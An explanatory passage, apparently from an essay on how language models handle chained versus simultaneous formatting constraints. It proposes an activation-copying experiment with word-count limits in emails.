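Some requests about form do chain, meaning that one step uses the result of another. If a prompt asks a model to sort the words "pear fig apple" alphabetically and then capitalise the first one, the answer is "Apple fig pear". Reversing the steps would give "apple fig Pear". But if the model has to sort the words and then put all of them in capitals, the answer is "APPLE FIG PEAR" whichever step comes first. A program could check that answer with two simultaneous constraints, one for word order and one for capitals. The tasks that Liu and colleagues built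 from swapping and capitalisation also have the same answer whichever step comes first, so success on them doesn't require the model to use the output of one operation as the input to the other.

A model that reasons before answering can apply simultaneous constraints one edit at a time. It might draft the email, make it formal, cut it to 50 words and then remove the word "meeting". Each edit must preserve what the earlier ones achieved, but replacing "meeting" with "a time for all of us to talk" could push the email over the limit again. The functions in these tests have no such requirement, since a translation step, for example, only has to translate the opposite it receives.

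The analogy works best within a single constraint. Suppose a model counts words (f) and then compares the count with the limit (g). "Under 50 words" and "exactly 50 words" would then share f and differ in g, just as the Spanish and German tasks share the step of finding the opposite. Researchers could test this by adapting Khandelwal and Pavlick's copying experiment. They would have the model write one email of "exactly 50 words" and another of "under 50 words". When the first email reached 45 words, they would copy the activations that seem to carry the count into the second email, which would be 20 words long. If both constraints use the same count, the model should begin wrapping up the second email as though it had almost run out of words.
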